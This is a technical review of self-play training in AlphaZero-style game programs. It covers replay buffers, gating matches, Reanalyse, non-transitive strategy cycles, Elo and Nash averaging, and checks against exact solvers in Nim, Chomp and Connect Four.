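Tian and colleagues tested successive networks, or checkpoints, from ELF OpenGo's main training run against three fixed opponents from an earlier run. The win rates rose overall but varied widely from one checkpoint to the next, even against the weaker opponents.

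Lowering the learning rate did not reduce the variation, even though a lower rate makes each update change the network less. Tian and colleagues cut the rate tenfold after 500,000 updates and again after 1 million. When they continued to 2 million updates at a rate of 10⁻⁵, the network barely improved and training became unstable.

They suggest that the games had become too similar. The buffer typically held games from more than 25 successive networks. At an ordinary learning rate, those networks differ, and so does their play. At a very low rate, they play almost the same way, so half a million games contain much less variety than they would at an ordinary rate. They also raise the possibility that the network had reached its limit. They propose a larger buffer for low learning rates, but they did not test one.

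### More rounds or more training per round

Wang (2021), in *Searching by learning*, a doctoral thesis at Leiden University, studied the balance between playing and training on a 6×6 Othello board. The program works in iterations. In each one it plays some games and then trains for several epochs, or passes through the stored examples. Wang trained a player for every combination of these settings:

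- 25, 50 or 75 iterations
- 10, 20 or 30 games per iteration
- 25, 50 or 75 simulations per move
- 5, 10 or 15 epochs per iteration

The 81 trained players and one random player then met in a tournament, with 10 games for each pair. The number of iterations mattered most. More epochs usually helped, but with the other three settings at their highest, 15 epochs produced a weaker player than 10, and Wang suspects overfitting. An extra epoch repeats examples the network has already seen, without adding new games from a better network as an extra iteration does.

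Part of the advantage of more iterations is more computation, because 75 iterations include three times as many games and epochs as 25. Wang therefore advises that, to save time, a program trained for many iterations can use few epochs and short searches. Each combination had only one training run, so chance could explain the difference between 10 and 15 epochs.

A separate test compared buffers covering the last 1, 20 and 40 iterations. The smallest buffer gave the lowest training loss, but this is poor evidence for small buffers because a narrow set of examples is easier to fit and the test did not compare playing strength. In *Analysis of Hyper-Parameters for AlphaZero-like Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2021), players' ratings on a 5×5 Connect Four board sometimes fell during training even as the loss fell.

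Braun ran into the same problem at a larger scale. His system starts with a small, fast network and trains a bigger one on the same buffer to replace it. At first, the bigger network took over once its training loss was low enough. Extra training on the same data had lowered its loss, but it was about 270 Elo points weaker than the network it replaced, which corresponds to an expected score of about 17%. Braun then required the bigger network to score at least 48% in two consecutive matches before it could take over.

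### The 55% test and continuous updates

After every 1,000 updates, AlphaGo Zero played the new network against the current best one for 400 games. The new network took over self-play only if it won at least 55% of them. A network of equal strength would pass this test by chance about 2.6% of the time, one that is 20 Elo points stronger about 20% of the time, and one that is 35 points stronger about half the time.

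The test keeps a network that has become worse from generating training data. It also holds back small improvements, and while candidates fail, the buffer keeps filling with games by the old network. The test offers little protection against a blind spot that both networks share, since neither can exploit it.

AlphaZero generates self-play games with each new network without testing it first, which keeps the data current. The replay buffer limits the damage from a bad network because it also holds games from earlier ones. At ELF OpenGo's rate, a network used for 1,000 updates produces about 13,000 games, or 2.6% of the buffer. But if a fault persists through many updates, games affected by it can still fill the buffer, because no test keeps the faulty networks out of self-play.

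Tian and colleagues trained small networks for 12 hours each, one under AlphaGo Zero's system and one with continuous updating, and the continuously updated network won 100 games to 0. However, their version of AlphaGo Zero's system abandoned unfinished games whenever the network changed and made self-play wait for training, so continuous updating produced more than five times as many games on their hardware. The result shows how much the waiting hurt training, but it does not isolate the effect of the 55% rule.

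Continuous updating also depends on self-play using the network that training produced. In Braun's system, a tool that loads new parameters into a faster copy of the network reported success, but the copy's move probabilities differed from the original's. Braun now compares the two networks' outputs on real positions before using the copy for self-play.

### Searching stored positions again

A program can refresh the training targets for stored positions without playing new games. As *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) puts it, "stored data are not frozen labels". Reanalyse, a technique DeepMind developed for MuZero, searches a stored position again with the latest network and uses the new visit shares as the policy target. The new search's average value can serve as the value target.

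Developers can choose what share of the training targets to produce this way. *Online and Offline Reinforcement Learning by Planning with a Learned Model* (2021) explains that at 100%, the program learns entirely from stored data. The first version of MuZero with this technique used fresh policy targets in 80% of updates and sampled each position 2.0 times on average instead of 0.1. Reusing results this often risks overfitting, so that version also gave the value loss a quarter of its usual weight. *ReZero* (2024) extends the idea to searching the entire buffer again.

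Reanalyse can correct the policy target for the queen sacrifice if the network has since learned that such positions are winning. The new search then gives the sacrifice many visits, even though no game has included it. But if the network still misjudges the sacrifice, the new search reproduces the old target.

Refreshing the value target can remove evidence of a mistake. If a new search of the lost position misses the refutation, its value overwrites the correct labels from the few games that Black won. A program can avoid this by refreshing only the policy target and keeping the recorded game result as the value target.

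Each new search also takes about as much computation as a move in a fresh game, which would supply a new position and eventually a new result. Braun built a version of Reanalyse for an earlier design but dropped it when he replaced that design. He did not measure whether it improved the network more than fresh games would have.

### Training data in a small-budget chess program

Braun's final run lasted 2.5 days, cost $43.20 in computer rental and produced 3.25 million games. With 100,000 simulations per move, the program reached a rating of about 3,250 on a scale based on matches against Stockfish at fixed search limits.

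Training draws four samples from the replay data for every new position that self-play adds. A block of 500 updates with batches of 2,048 uses 1,024,000 samples, so it can start only after self-play has added 256,000 new positions. Braun compared ratios of four, 6.25 and eight in tests of about 90 minutes and found similar playing strength. He chose four because it keeps the data fresher. The tests were probably too short to reveal overfitting that builds up slowly.

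Training also favours positions where the search disagreed with the network. It draws 70% of its positions according to how much the search changed the network's move probabilities, and the rest uniformly. When the search repeats the network's mistake, there is no disagreement, so the position comes up mainly in the uniform draws.

Braun also tried KataGo's mixture of fast and full searches, with 600 simulations on a quarter of the moves and 150 on the rest. The fast searches used 43% of the simulations, but their positions did not become main training examples. They still chose moves, which helped finish games and produce results for the value network. They also influenced which positions later games started from, and supplied some targets for an extra network output that predicts the next move's search result.

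Braun judged this a poor trade-off in chess, where games are shorter than in Go and the value network was already learning. His final program runs a full search for every recorded move. He based this choice on that reasoning and on the fast searches' inefficient use of the graphics cards, not on a match between networks trained both ways, so it is weaker evidence than Wu's measured gain in Go.

Another experiment measured the effect of using short searches as policy targets. An extra network output predicted how much search each position needed, and the program divided its simulations accordingly. With about the same total computation, the policy targets came closer to those of a very deep search, but the trained networks were roughly 60 to 100 Elo weaker than comparable networks trained with a fixed search budget per position. Almost 9% of positions had received only an eighth of the normal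 search. Braun suggests that the targets for these positions stayed too close to the network's priors to teach it much.

The most harmful shortcut was in how an earlier design handled late positions. To keep very long endings from dominating the buffer, it left these positions out of the main training data and searched them only briefly. The network then often failed to win from winning positions before the game reached its move limit. When a game reached the limit, the program used the value from a short search as the result for every stored position in that game. At the worst point, 27–32% of games reached the limit, and 36–38% of new training positions had one of these substitute results. These unreliable labels made the network worse at finishing games, so more games reached the limit.

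The problem could persist after new positions replaced the old ones in the buffer, because a network trained on the old positions was generating the new ones. Braun restored full searches and training examples for endgames, and added a full search at the move limit. The program could then finish games again, but he had changed several other settings at the same time and could not tell how much each change helped.

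## Training against oneself: strategy cycles and misleading ratings

When the last games against an old strategy leave the replay buffer, a network can forget how to beat that strategy. Its newest version may then beat the version just before it but lose to one from much earlier in training. Such results are non-transitive, meaning that A beats B and B beats C, but C beats A. These cycles can prevent a self-play system from improving while its ratings keep rising.

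### Best responses and unexploitable strategies

A best response to a strategy is a strategy that scores highest against it. A strategy's exploitability is how much a best response gains against it, on average, compared with the result of correct play by both sides. An unexploitable strategy has zero exploitability, so an opponent gains nothing even from knowing it in full.

In rock-paper-scissors, with +1 for a win and -1 for a loss, a player who always chooses rock has an exploitability of 1, because paper wins every time. A player who chooses among the three moves at random with equal probability has an exploitability of 0, because every reply scores zero on average.

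Suppose a system learns rock-paper-scissors by always training a best response to its latest version. If version 1 plays rock, then version 2 plays paper, version 3 plays scissors and version 4 plays rock again. Each new version wins all its games against the one before, but version 4 is identical to version 1, and every version has an exploitability of 1.

Fictitious play instead chooses the best response to the average of all past moves. After one rock, the best response is paper. After one rock and one paper, it is still paper, which beats rock and ties with paper. After one rock and two papers, paper and scissors score equally well. We assume the player breaks ties by repeating its last move, so it plays paper again. After one rock and three papers, scissors scores best. The table shows the totals each time the best response changes.

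| Rounds so far | Rock | Paper | Scissors | Best response to the average | Its average score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 | Paper | 1.00 |
| 4 | 1 | 3 | 0 | Scissors | 0.50 |
| 10 | 1 | 3 | 6 | Rock | 0.30 |
| 19 | 10 | 3 | 6 | Paper | 0.21 |
| 31 | 10 | 15 | 6 | Scissors | 0.16 |
| 46 | 10 | 15 | 21 | Rock | 0.13 |

The player still cycles from rock to paper to scissors, but it stays with each move for longer, and the totals even out. The last column shows the exploitability of the average, which falls to about 0.008 after 10,000 rounds. The latest move is always exploitable because another move beats it. AlphaZero plays its matches with its latest network, not with an average of all its networks.

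Abernethy, Lazarsfeld and Wibisono (2026), in *Arbitrarily Slow Polynomial Convergence of Fictitious Play*, trace fictitious play to Brown in 1951, the same year Robinson proved that it converges in every two-player zero-sum game. In the example above, exploitability falls roughly as 1/√t after t rounds, so halving it takes four times as many rounds. Abernethy and colleagues give a computer-checked proof that convergence can be far slower in other games. For every whole number k ≥ 2, they construct a game with (k + 1)² − 5 moves per player in which exploitability falls as t^(−1/k). With k = 10, each player has 116 moves, and halving the exploitability takes about 1,000 times as many rounds.

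### Why cycles can occur in chess and Go

Playing rock-paper-scissors well requires randomness because neither player sees the other's choice before making their own. In a game with perfect information, a player sees the opponent's move before replying. Every position has a correct value, so a player could fix in advance one move for each position that preserves it. This player would never lose from a won or drawn position, even against an opponent who knew every choice beforehand. Nobody could beat this player over a pair of games with colours swapped, so it can't be part of a cycle.

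Imperfect players can still form cycles. Suppose version 1 of a Go program wins games with trap A. Version 2 learns to avoid trap A and beats version 1 with trap B. Version 3 learns to avoid trap B and beats version 2 with trap C. By then, trap A has dropped out of the buffer and version 3 has forgotten the defence, so version 1 beats it. A perfect player would know all three defences, and the network may well be large enough to hold them, but its training data never include all three at once.

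A replay buffer mixes games from many versions, but in each game a version played against itself. Version 3, for example, never has to counter version 1, so the buffer doesn't turn self-play into fictitious play.

### Does skill remove the cycles?

Balduzzi, Garnelo and colleagues (2019), in *Open-ended Learning in Symmetric Zero-sum Games*, show that self-play can fail completely. They prove that any two-player zero-sum game between trained agents splits into a transitive part and a cyclic part. In the transitive part, the result depends only on the difference between two ratings:

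φ(v, w) = f(v) − f(w)

The function φ(v, w) measures how well agent v does against agent w. In the transitive part of a game, an agent that beats the latest version also beats all earlier ones, which is the assumption behind self-play. In the cyclic part, each agent's wins against some opponents balance its losses against others.

Their simplest cyclic example is the disc game. Each agent is a point on a disc, and v = (v₁, v₂) scores v₁w₂ − v₂w₁ against w = (w₁, w₂). For two points on the rim, v wins if it lies less than half a turn clockwise from w. An agent playing against itself therefore always improves fastest by moving clockwise, so self-play carries it around the rim. If each version is 10 degrees clockwise from the last, every version beats its predecessor by the same margin, but version 19 only ties with version 1, and version 20 loses to it.

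Balduzzi and colleagues also tested training methods on two games in which players divide limited resources, Colonel Blotto and a variant called differentiable Lotto. Self-play did much worse than methods that keep a population of agents and train each new one against a mixture of them. They acknowledge that self-play has worked well in chess and Go, and they associate cycles mainly with games that have simultaneous moves or hidden information. They establish that self-play needs a mostly transitive game, but not how transitive chess and Go are.

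*Real World Games Look Like Spinning Tops* (Czarnecki, Gidel and colleagues, 2020) argues that such games become more transitive as players improve. It first proves that Go contains a cycle of at least 2^1000 strategies. In the proof, each player first uses its stones on one half of the board to encode an identification number. Both players then look up the pair of numbers in a table and play so that the listed player wins. The table can list either player as the winner for each pair, so the results can form a cycle.

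These strategies are weak, since no sensible player would deliberately lose a game because of a number in a table. Czarnecki and colleagues hypothesise that a game people enjoy has the shape of a spinning top, where height represents skill and width represents the number of strategies that beat one another in cycles. The top is narrow at the bottom, where players try to lose, wide in the middle, and narrow again among the best players.

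If a game has this shape, a large enough population ensures progress. In the idealised version, strategies form layers, and every strategy in a higher layer beats every strategy in a lower one. If the population contains a whole layer, a new strategy that beats every member must come from a higher layer, because a strategy in the same layer would have to beat itself. The population has to be as large as the widest layer it passes through, and the narrower layers near the top require fewer members.

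Czarnecki and colleagues tested the idea with about 1,000 players per game, made by varying the search depth and random seeds of ordinary search programs. They measured width by Nash clustering, which finds the mixture of players that no other player beats on average, removes the players in that mixture, and repeats on the rest. In 3×3 Go, the groups were largest at intermediate skill and smaller at either extreme, though even the strongest group contained more than one strategy. In simulated training, small populations cycled between strategies. Populations above a critical size reached the best strategies in nearly every game people play, but no population size helped in the disc game.

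But none of these players had trained to beat a particular opponent. A generally poor player that beats one very strong program would violate the layered structure, and varying the search depth is unlikely to produce such a player. Czarnecki and colleagues themselves note that training to beat certain opponents may produce a strategy that does so but is otherwise weak, and they cite the exploits that people found in OpenAI Five, a program for the video game Dota 2.

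### Measurements in chess and Go

The largest measurement of these cycles, *Measuring the Non-Transitivity in Chess* (Sanjaya, Wang and Yang, 2021), uses over a billion online games between humans. It groups players into narrow rating bands, treats each band as one strategy, and counts the cycles among three bands. Cycles were most common between ratings of 1300 and 1700 and became rarer above and below, as the spinning-top model predicts. In simulated training on these data, populations of 50 or more converged. *JiangJun* (2023) reports a similar shape in more than 10,000 human games of xiangqi (Chinese chess).

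The number of games makes this support look stronger than it is. Each band averages thousands of players with different styles, which hides cycles between individuals. Chance can also create false cycles between neighbouring bands, whose players are nearly equal. When two bands had no games against each other, Sanjaya and colleagues filled in the score that Elo predicts, and Elo predictions can't form a cycle. Real results are most plentiful between 1300 and 1700, where most players are rated, so the narrow ends of the spinning top may partly reflect missing games.

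In Go, researchers have measured cycles between individual programs. *Re-evaluating Evaluation* (Balduzzi, Tuyls and colleagues, 2018) analysed results from the 2016 AlphaGo paper for two reduced versions of AlphaGo, one with a value network and one with a policy network, and an older program, Zen. The value-network version won 70% of its games against the policy-network version, which won all of its games against Zen. Zen in turn won 60% of its games against the value-network version. Elo ratings fitted to eight programs, including these three, predicted the wrong winner in two of the three pairings.

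*SAI, a Sensible Artificial Intelligence that plays Go* (Morandin, Amato and colleagues, 2018) reports a closer test of self-play, using Leela Zero, an open-source program modelled on AlphaGo Zero, on a 7×7 board. A new network replaced the current best only after beating it. In several runs, every training phase produced a network that won convincingly, even after the style of play had stopped changing. When Morandin and colleagues matched networks that were further apart in training, they easily found cycles of three or more networks, some with very large margins. A test against the previous best, like AlphaGo Zero's 55% rule, therefore can't prevent a system from cycling.

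Morandin and colleagues set the komi for these networks at 9.5, half a point above the fair value, so White wins with correct play. They report that once a run played White almost perfectly, its play as Black typically got worse in random ways, as it kept trying tricks that might still beat White. If each new network learned a different trick and forgot the defence to an old one, we would expect the cycles they saw. Cycles in networks this strong are hard to reconcile with the idea that cycles disappear near perfect play.

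Morandin and colleagues think the problem is mainly specific to 7×7 Go. On the full board, Leela Zero's ratings were inflated, but matches against older networks and a fixed set of other opponents showed that it was improving. ELF OpenGo also improved on the full board, with uneven but rising win rates against fixed opponents. The strongest of those opponents had won all 20 of its games against top professionals. Tian and colleagues report that the new networks matched it after about a million updates and won 60% of games against it by the end. So cycles don't stop self-play from producing stronger Go programs, although matches against a few fixed opponents can't rule out particular weaknesses.

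### How Elo hides a decline

Developers often rate each network by its result against the previous one and add up the rating differences. A score of 55% corresponds to a difference of about 35 Elo points, so if a hundred networks in a row each score 55% against their predecessor, the rating rises by about 3,500 points. The total would be the same even if the networks were cycling through the same strategies and the last one lost to the first.

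The total also depends on how often the developers hold matches. Suppose the second network wins 75% of its games against the first, and the third wins 75% against the second. Each step adds 191 points, and the total of 382 implies that the third network will win 90% of its games against the first. If it actually wins 85%, a direct match gives a difference of only 301 points. ELF OpenGo's self-play rating was higher when Tian and colleagues compared networks every 25,000 updates than when they did so every 50,000.

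Playing every network against every other removes the dependence on consecutive matches, but Elo ratings can still mislead. Rock, paper and scissors all get the same rating, which predicts an even match between any two of them. Balduzzi, Tuyls and colleagues point out that a player's rating also rises if the tournament includes many copies of an opponent it beats, and successive networks from one training run can be close to copies. *On the Limitations of the Elo, Real-World Games are Transitive, not Additive* (Bertrand, Czarnecki and Gidel, 2022) proves that Elo fails even in some simple transitive games, because it assumes that differences in strength add up.

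### Nash averaging

Balduzzi, Tuyls and colleagues proposed Nash averaging as an alternative. It starts from a table of results between all pairs of players, converting each win probability p_ij into

A_ij = log(p_ij / (1 − p_ij))

An even match gives 0, and a 99% chance of winning gives about 4.6. Two imaginary managers then each pick a player from the table, choosing at random if they like, and receive the corresponding entry as their score. The method finds the probabilities p* that no rival manager can beat on average. If several sets of probabilities qualify, it takes the most evenly spread one. Each player's rating is its average result against that mixture:

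n_i = Σ_j A_ij p*_j

If A beats B, B beats C and C beats A, each 99% of the time, Nash averaging gives each player a third of the weight and rates all three at zero. Adding an exact copy of C changes the simple average to +1.15 for B and -1.15 for A, because B gains an opponent it beats and A gains one it loses to. Nash averaging splits C's third between the two copies and still rates everyone at zero. If the players have a clear order with a single best player, Nash averaging puts all the weight on that player and rates the others by their results against it.

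Tian and colleagues applied Nash averaging to a tournament among versions of ELF OpenGo's network saved every 50,000 updates. The Nash ratings fell noticeably between 300,000 and 400,000 updates, but the self-play Elo rating followed a mostly steady upward trend and did not show the decline. The Elo rating compared each network only with its predecessor, whereas Nash averaging compared it with a mixture of networks that no network in the tournament could beat.

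Nash averaging requires more games, since a tournament among 30 networks has 435 pairings, compared with 29 matches between consecutive networks. Small changes in the results can also move the mixture abruptly from several players to one. *Evaluating Agents using Social Choice Theory* (2023) objects that, when Nash averaging rates agents on a set of tasks, it may base the ratings on only a few tasks and ignore the rest of the data. *Active Evaluation of General Agents* (2026) still lists Nash averaging among the current methods, alongside Elo and methods based on voting.

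Nash averaging depends on which players are in the tournament. If every network from a run falls into the same trap and none has learned to set it, the results won't show the weakness. Adding players from outside the run helps. Morandin and colleagues rated each new 7×7 network on 100 games against each of 15 fixed networks from earlier runs. The results also showed which opponents it struggled against.

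### Past opponents, populations and exploiters

The simplest remedy is to play some training games against old versions of the learner. Fictitious self-play picks each opponent at random from all past versions, so a defence against trap A stays useful. According to *Robust Agents in Open-Ended Worlds* (2025), this prevents the cycles but wastes many games on opponents too weak to teach the learner anything.

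Prioritised fictitious self-play chooses opponents by how hard they are to beat. If x is the learner's chance of beating an old version, one rule chooses that version with a probability proportional to (1 − x)^p. With p = 2, an opponent that wins half its games is 25 times as likely to be chosen as one that wins a tenth. Another rule uses x(1 − x), which favours opponents of about the same strength as the learner. Both rules need up-to-date estimates of x for every stored opponent. Another drawback for an AlphaZero-style system is that each game against an old version supplies about half as many policy targets as a game of self-play, if only the current network's moves are used as targets.

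Old versions from one run may all play alike, so some systems train a population of deliberately different players. *Modelling Behavioural Diversity for Learning in Open-Ended Games* (2021) warns that population methods get stuck in local cycles that are easy to exploit if they fail to find diverse strategies. *Diversifying AI* (2023) applies the idea to chess with AZ_db, a team of AlphaZero players trained to be both strong and different from one another. It is hard to determine in advance how many players a system needs. According to Czarnecki and colleagues, measuring the widest layer would require going through the whole game tree, which would be enough to solve the game.

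A third approach trains exploiters, players whose only task is to beat the main player. AlphaStar, DeepMind's program for the video game StarCraft II, used them in a league with its main agents and past versions. An exploiter can be useful even if it is weak against everyone else, because each of its wins gives the main player an example of a mistake. However, each exploiter is an additional player to train, and the weaknesses it finds become outdated as the main player changes.

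*Digital Red Queen* (Kumar, Bahlous-Boldi and colleagues, 2026) used a language model to write programs for Core War, a game in which programs try to crash each other inside a simulated computer. A program that had to beat only one opponent typically defeated 28% of a set of human-written programs. When each new program had to beat all of its predecessors, the programs became more general with every round. This is good evidence for keeping old opponents, although Core War is very different from a board game with perfect information. Each new opponent also changes the training less as the pool grows.

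*AlphaExploitem* (2026) trains a poker agent against a league of strong versions of itself, a changing buffer of past versions, and a fixed set of deliberately flawed players written by hand. The flawed players make mistakes that the agent might never make in self-play, but they don't adapt, and they cover only the types of mistake their designers thought of.

Playing against any of these pools exposes a mistake only if some member has found the refutation. In the example of the lost position, old versions of Black miss the winning reply at least as often as the current one, so playing against them keeps White's value too high. An exploiter has a better chance of finding the reply because it can train against a frozen copy of the main player and keep returning to whatever wins. Researchers used this approach to train opponents to beat KataGo.

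## Tests against exact solutions: Nim, Chomp, Connect Four and endgames

Training an opponent to beat a program can fail to expose a serious weakness. In some games and endgames, researchers can test the program more directly by checking every move it makes against an oracle, which is a solver or table that gives the exact result and best moves for a position. This catches mistakes whether or not an opponent would have punished them.

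Self-play has no exact solution to check against, so its game results can support a value of +0.8 for a lost position whose true value is −1. Husna and Müller (2025), in *Analysing KataGo*, describe an early case from Awari, a game of sowing and capturing seeds. Two top programs were thought to play almost perfectly, but a complete database showed that one chose a correct move only 82% of the time and the other 87%.

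### Nim and Grundy numbers

In Nim, players take turns removing stones from several heaps. A move takes any number of stones from one heap, and whoever takes the last stone wins. To find the winner, write each heap's size in binary and count the 1s in each column. If every count is even, the player to move loses against correct play. If any count is odd, the player to move can win by making them all even. Here is the calculation for heaps of 3, 4 and 6:

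| Heap | Fours | Twos | Ones |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| 4 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| 6 | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| Number of 1s | 2 | 2 | 1 |

The last column is odd, so the player to move wins. The only winning move takes one stone from the heap of 3, which leaves 2, 4 and 6. Any reply by the opponent changes at least one digit of one heap and makes some column odd, and the first player can always make every column even again. The nim-sum is the binary number with a 1 in each odd column, so it is 1 before the winning move and 0 after it.

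The same arithmetic applies to any game that must end, in which both players have the same moves available from each position and whoever moves last wins. Each position in such a game has a Grundy number, the smallest whole number that is not the Grundy number of any position one move away. In the earlier stone game, where a move takes one or two stones from a single pile, the empty pile has Grundy number 0. A pile of one can only become empty, so its number is 1. A pile of two can become empty or a pile of one, so its number is 2. A pile of three can become a pile of one or two, whose numbers are 1 and 2, so its number is 0, and the pattern 0, 1, 2 repeats. A position is lost for the player to move exactly when its number is 0, so piles of three and six are lost.

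A position with Grundy number g behaves like a Nim heap of g stones, so players can combine the Grundy numbers of several piles as they would Nim heaps. For example, piles of four and two have Grundy numbers 1 and 2. Taking one stone from the pile of two is a winning move because it makes both numbers 1.

The rule is easy to compute but hard to learn from similar examples. It depends on parity (whether a count is odd or even), so a single unseen digit can reverse the answer. Part of a Go board is usually enough to indicate who is ahead, whereas in Nim, hiding one heap can make it impossible to tell anything about the winner from the others.

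### Self-play on larger Nim boards

In *Impartial Games*, Zhou and Riis (2022) trained an AlphaZero-style system on Nim boards with five, six and seven heaps. The five-heap board started with heaps of 1, 3, 5, 7 and 9 stones. The six-heap board added a heap of 11, and the seven-heap board added heaps of 11 and 13. They used an LSTM, a network that reads its input in sequence, because an LSTM can in theory compute parity exactly.

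| Heaps | Possible positions | Simulations per move | Value network's accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 3,840 | 50 | 90% |
| 6 | 46,080 | 60 | just over 60% |
| 7 | 645,120 | 100 | about 50% |

In Nim with seven heaps, the policy network picked a winning move hardly more often than random choice would. Neither the training losses nor the Elo rating showed that the network had not learned how to win. Both losses fell, and the rating, based on matches against all earlier versions, rose until it flattened after about 420 rounds of training.

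Answering "won" for every five-heap position would also score 90%, because 384 of the 3,840 positions are lost for the player to move. On six and seven heaps, more than 92% of positions are won, so the same constant answer should have easily beaten the network on a random sample.

One Nim position shows how policy and value errors combined. With heaps of 1, 3, 5, 5 and 9, the only winning move is to take seven stones from the heap of 9. The policy network gave 97.4% to taking eight. The value network correctly rated that move as very bad, which should have shifted the search toward other moves. But the winning move's share of the search works out to one visit after 64 simulations, still one after 65,536, and about nine after 4.2 million. The moves the search visited more had average values of about −0.75 or worse, so the value network had probably scored the position after the winning move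 as almost lost too.

More search did find the winning move in a six-heap position with heaps of 1, 3, 3, 5, 4 and 10, which is to take the whole heap of 10. That move got three visits in the first 1,024 simulations, 54% of the visits by 65,536 and 99% by 4.2 million. Training used 60 simulations per move on this board, far too few for the search to find the move and for the policy target to reflect it. In the starting position with seven heaps, the priors were nearly uniform and all the values were close to zero. After 4.2 million simulations, two of the winning moves had only about 1% of the visits each.

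Zhou and Riis ran two controls on the five-heap board. In the first, they replaced the network with tables that stored a policy and a value for every position. The policy table became about twice as accurate as the policy network, so some of the policy network's errors come from how it generalises. But both tables were wrong on about a fifth of positions, and the value table did no better than the value network. Since a table can store any answer, these remaining errors must come from the training data or the search.

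In the second control, each player could take stones only from their own heaps. The best strategy is then to take one stone at a time, which doesn't involve parity, and the policy network learned it within ten rounds. This supports the view that parity is the obstacle in Nim, although the new game is also far easier in other ways.

Zhou and Riis distinguish a champion, which wins from the standard starting position, from an expert, which plays correctly in every legal position. Suppose a game of Nim starts with one heap of two stones and 100 heaps of one. Taking the whole heap of two wins, because the players then take turns removing the 100 single stones and the first player gets the last one. A program can become a champion by learning that one move. To become an expert, it also has to play correctly when the heap of two remains and any number of single stones are gone, which requires telling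 whether the number left is odd or even.

They do not claim that AlphaZero-style systems can never master Nim. Their network depends on the order of the heaps, which is irrelevant to the game, and they did not test Gumbel AlphaZero or other architectures. A network can encode the rule for small boards. *Zero-Shot Weight-Space Programming Across a Difficulty-Graded Ladder of Two-Player Games* (2026) describes a network whose weights were constructed directly instead of trained. It never loses a won position in three-heap Nim with up to seven stones per heap.

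### Showing the network the previous position

Riis (2024), in *Overcoming a Learning Bottleneck in Impartial Games*, asks what extra information would make Nim easier. He first proves that networks with a fixed number of layers and tightly limited thresholds cannot play Nim correctly on boards of every size. The proof uses a board with one heap of two stones and many heaps of one stone or none. The only winning move takes both stones from the heap of two if the number of single stones is even, and one if it is odd. Choosing the move requires computing parity over the whole board, which such networks cannot do. Ordinary networks do not meet the theorem's restrictions, so the proof alone does not explain the training failures.

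His main remedy is a multi-frame input, which shows the network the previous position as well as the current one. Nim doesn't need a history, but each move changes only one heap, so a player who sees the opponent's change can cancel it without computing the nim-sum of all the heaps. Suppose the heaps are 3, 5 and 6, with a nim-sum of 0, and the opponent reduces the 5 to 4. This changes the last binary digit of one heap. Reducing the 3 to 2 changes the last digit of another heap and brings the nim-sum back to 0.

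The shortcut works only if the earlier position was lost for the opponent. A player who follows it from a single heap of two stones, with no previous moves, has nothing to cancel. If the player takes one stone by default, the opponent takes the other and wins, although the player could have won by taking both.

Riis tested the idea on 20 heaps of up to 15 stones, using a million examples labelled with all the correct replies. In every example the earlier position had a nim-sum of 0. The network given one position chose a correct reply about 8% of the time throughout training. The network given two reached 54% after 23 passes through the data, 88% after 45 and over 99.99% after 178. After 23 passes, all but two of its 46,206 mistakes were wrong only in the last binary digit of the required change.

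This was a single training run of supervised learning on perfect labels. A self-play system would first have to leave its opponent in lost positions without knowing which positions are lost, and early in training its moves would rarely do so.

Riis also examined whether search could supply the missing information, using a simplified search in which both players follow one fixed policy to the end of the game and only the winner is recorded. For the policies studied, the outcome gives one bit of information about the nim-sum, and replaying the game adds nothing. Four policies, which take stones in lots of one, two, four and eight respectively, together give the full nim-sum for heaps of up to 15. Among networks trained to copy these policies, one alone correctly classified 76.8% of 2,000 positions as won or lost, and all four together classified every position correctly. AlphaZero's search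 is less restricted, but the result shows that repeated simulations can fail to add evidence.

### Chomp and Connect Four against exact solvers

Kong and colleagues tested multi-frame inputs in actual self-play, along with a remedy that uses the oracle as a teacher. Their first game, Chomp, also has Grundy numbers. On a square board, the winning first bite takes the square diagonally next to the poisoned corner and everything beyond it. This leaves two arms that are equal Nim heaps, and the first player then copies each of the opponent's bites on the other arm. In example games on 9×9 and 10×10 boards, plain AlphaZero played this strategy without a mistake. The first player can also win on other rectangles, but there is no known general rule for how. On the 10×11 board, only one of the 110 possible first bites wins, according to the solver.

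The second game was standard Connect Four on a 6×7 board. For each setting, Kong and colleagues trained three systems from different random seeds and recorded 20 complete games from each. For each game, they also tested between 34 and 56 positions reached by random moves.

| Game | Training | Moves matching the oracle | Perfect games out of 60 | Matches in random positions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
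| Connect Four | Plain | 78.5% | 0 | 58.9% |
| Connect Four | Oracle loss | 84.9% | 0 | 76.8% |
| Chomp 9×10 | Plain | 60.9% | 0 | 50.0% |
| Chomp 9×10 | Multi-frame | 48.3% | 0 | 17.6% |
| Chomp 9×10 | Oracle loss | 94.8% | 34 | 100% |
| Chomp 10×11 | Plain | 47.4% | 0 | 40.0% |
| Chomp 10×11 | Multi-frame | 46.3% | 0 | 28.6% |
| Chomp 10×11 | Oracle loss | 100% | 60 | 82.9% |

The Chomp scores count only moves from won positions, since every move from a lost position loses. Plain AlphaZero got the first move wrong in all 120 games on the rectangular boards. Its match rates would have been even lower without its accurate late play.

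The Connect Four solver ranks faster wins and slower losses higher, so a move can keep the correct result and still count as a mistake. But plain AlphaZero also made mistakes that changed the result. In one example game, it turned a won position into a lost one by opening near the edge of the board. On average, its first mismatch with the solver came within the first two moves.

The multi-frame version took the three most recent positions as input and did no better than the plain one. A bite in Chomp removes a whole block of squares, and no simple comparison of two boards gives the change in Grundy number. Riis's shortcut also requires that the network's own last move left the opponent in a lost position, which it seldom did.

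The oracle-based version, AZAL, adds a third term to the training loss:

L = L_policy + L_value + λ · L_aux

L_aux is the cross-entropy between the network's move probabilities and a target that puts nearly all its weight on the moves the solver considers best. The search, the self-play games and the value targets stay the same. With L_aux, the same network played 60 perfect games on the 10×11 board, so network size does not explain the plain system's failure there. But AZAL still chose a wrong move in 6 of the 35 random positions on that board, which makes it a champion but not an expert in Zhou and Riis's terms. In Connect Four, AZAL's first mismatch came later, after about five moves on average, but every game still contained at least one.

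### Lost positions that the loser went on to win

Kong and colleagues also searched their recorded games for positions where the player to move was losing, according to the oracle, but went on to win. In plain Connect Four, this happened in 117 of 814 lost positions, or 14.4%. In training, each of these would have received a value target of +1 instead of −1.

If the other 697 positions had all ended in losses, the average target would have been −0.71, which still has the right sign. The average could be far worse for particular positions, as in the example where Black finds the refutation in only one game in ten. One late blunder also mislabels every earlier position in which the eventual winner was losing, so the 117 mislabeled positions are not independent errors.

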